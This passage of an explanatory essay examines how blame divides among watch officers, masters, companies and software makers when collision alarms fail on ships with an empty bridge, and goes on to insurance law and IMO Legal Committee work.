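Suppose an officer who has been woken for nothing several times in a week silences the next call from bed, and the ship hits another vessel. The officer had reason to doubt the warning but still deserves some blame for ignoring it. If only about one call in six is needed, as in the earlier invented example, each ignored call has about a one-in-six chance of involving a ship that the officer needed to deal with, and the officer would have lost only a few minutes' sleep by checking.

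The company deserves more of the blame than the officer if it knew about the false alarms, because its managers had weeks to read the logs and repair the system, while the officer made a bad decision half-asleep. SOLAS requires companies to have a safety management system through which crews report such problems and managers correct them, so unanswered complaints would be strong evidence against the company. If the fault was present when the ship sailed, cargo owners could also argue that the ship was unseaworthy. A master who never passed on the complaints shares the blame.

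The software maker's responsibility depends on what it promised and whether it knew how the system performed in service. It may also have to explain why an officer could dismiss a collision alarm from bed on its panel, despite the Code's provision on where to acknowledge such alarms.

### A limit the master had relaxed

Suppose the master lowers the alarm's limit for closest point of approach (CPA) from 1.5 miles to half a mile so that the crew can sleep, and a ship comes dangerously close before the alarm sounds. The master is answerable because he or she knew about the setting and controlled it. The officer on call is not to blame for the setting unless the officer knew it was unsafe and did not object.

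If a setting of half a mile is within the range that the company had tested and allowed, the company had left the choice to the master and has to justify the range. If it is outside that range, the master is at fault, but the software maker and the company also have to explain why the system accepted the setting, because under the Code nobody should use software beyond what the ship's approved description of its operations allows. In either case, a company that complained about interrupted rest hours but rejected every request for another officer would share the blame.

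The carrier's liability for lost or damaged cargo can depend heavily on when the master changed the alarm limit. If it was before departure, the cargo owners can argue that the ship was unseaworthy, as *CMA CGM Libra* was. If it was in mid-ocean, the carrier can call it negligent navigation and may owe them nothing. The log should therefore record the time of each change and who made it.

### Blaming the nearest person

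In practice, blame may not follow the distinctions in these cases. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the human closest to an automated system for failures that person had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

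One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct reading of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but plant managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks, and designers had built the control room that misled the operators.

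Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. But her job was to watch the road throughout, so her role was closer to that of a supervising officer than to that of an officer asleep in a cabin.

For ships, the evidence comes from the University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)*, a project on shore operators that involved Swedish researchers. The researchers held shadow trials in which maritime practitioners worked through the role of a remote operations centre. One of the researchers' three main concerns was that operators could be unfairly blamed when automation breaks down, because they lack meaningful influence over the situation. This concern came from the trials, not from actual accidents.

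Elish's cases show how newspapers and commissions assigned blame, not how a court would treat a ship's officer. Still, an officer on call risks being blamed in the same way. Investigators can interview the officer on the first day but may need months to understand the software. It is also easier to report that the officer took nine minutes to respond than to explain that a radar filter was unsuitable.

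### Why one master stays responsible

Many in the industry see good reasons to keep responsibility with the master. In *Accountability in an autonomous era* (Andrews, 2024), Ross Macfarlane of the training organisation MASSPeople says responsibility "always comes back to the master", even if a crew member's failure led to the incident. He thinks this could continue on partly autonomous ships with a captain on board. gCaptain reports that IMO's earlier review of its treaties left the master's legal role unresolved, and the Code now settles part of that question.

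Holding one person responsible has practical advantages. Pilots, shore stations and rescue services need to know whose decision counts, and a duty shared among five companies can easily go unperformed. A master who will have to answer for an accident also has a motive to test the alarm and to refuse to leave the bridge empty on a bad night. Masters are already responsible for their ships every night while they sleep and an officer has the watch.

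These are good reasons for giving the master an undivided duty, but they do not show that the master deserves the blame whenever the ship fails. When a competent officer of the watch makes a mistake, people do not usually blame a sleeping master who gave proper orders, and the same should hold when approved software fails. Unlike an officer, software cannot be held answerable, so the share of the blame an officer would have borne has to pass to the company that chose the software or the one that made it, rather than to the master by default.

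The duty is also fair only if the master can actually refuse to leave the bridge empty. IMO preserves the master's overriding authority in the Code, but a master with two officers and no spare cabin for a third may be unable to keep a full watch for long. If the company leaves the master no practical alternative to an empty bridge, the company should answer for the consequences.

Ramidi (2026), in *The MASS Code*, proposes that before any accident, companies draw up a "decision-responsibility map" showing who may change the voyage plan, override the software or authorise operation in a degraded mode. Without one, he warns, investigations may become disputes over contract wording. For an empty bridge, the map should also show who set each alarm limit, who may relax it, and which manager must act when false alarms become too frequent. The map would leave the master's duty undivided while showing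 who else had knowledge and control.

### Insurance and IMO's Legal Committee

Whoever is at fault, an insurer will usually pay. Shipowners insure damage to the ship with hull insurers, and their liability to others mostly with mutual associations called P&I clubs. Under English law, a hull insurer under a fixed-period policy need not pay for a loss caused by unseaworthiness if the owner knowingly sent the ship to sea in that condition. In the *Star Sea* case of 2001, the House of Lords held that an owner who suspects the ship is unseaworthy and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing. An owner who suspects that the alarm is failing therefore risks losing cover by refusing to look at the logs.

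Victims of some kinds of damage do not have to prove fault, so they do not need to find out whether an alarm sounded. The Bunkers Convention already makes shipowners pay for fuel oil spills, with few exceptions. A similar convention on hazardous cargo should enter into force in November 2027, according to LISCR (2026), the company that runs Liberia's ship registry. An estimated 65,000 ships will then need certificates of compulsory insurance. Neither convention gives a comparable right to fishermen whose boat is run down.

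An insurance certificate is only useful if the insurer pays. LISCR reports that in April 2026 IMO's Legal Committee discussed a case in which a ship had sunk and claimants could not effectively enforce its insurance. The committee was concerned that some flag registries lack the capacity to assess insurers properly. A flag state that allows a ship to sail with no one on the bridge should therefore check the ship's insurance as carefully as it checks the alarm.

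The Legal Committee has not yet written liability rules for autonomous ships. In April it adopted a revised road map for the subject but declined to set up a working group for its next session, because it considered this premature until the Maritime Safety Committee had made progress with the MASS Code. Hill Dickinson suggests that until the Legal Committee acts, shipowners and their customers may settle some of the open questions in their contracts. Such contracts can divide liability costs between the companies that sign them, but they cannot bind outsiders, such as the crew of a fishing boat.

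IMO's Legal Committee has done more for seafarers facing criminal charges. In March 2025 it adopted guidelines on the fair treatment of seafarers detained in foreign countries over alleged crimes, according to *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112)* (2025). They cover due process, protection from arbitrary detention and coercion, and the right to wages and medical care during proceedings. A year later, delegates were still concerned about arbitrary detention and long proceedings, and wanted countries to train police and prosecutors to use the guidelines. That training should include how to secure and read a ship's alarm logs, since they may be the only proof that the officer was never called.
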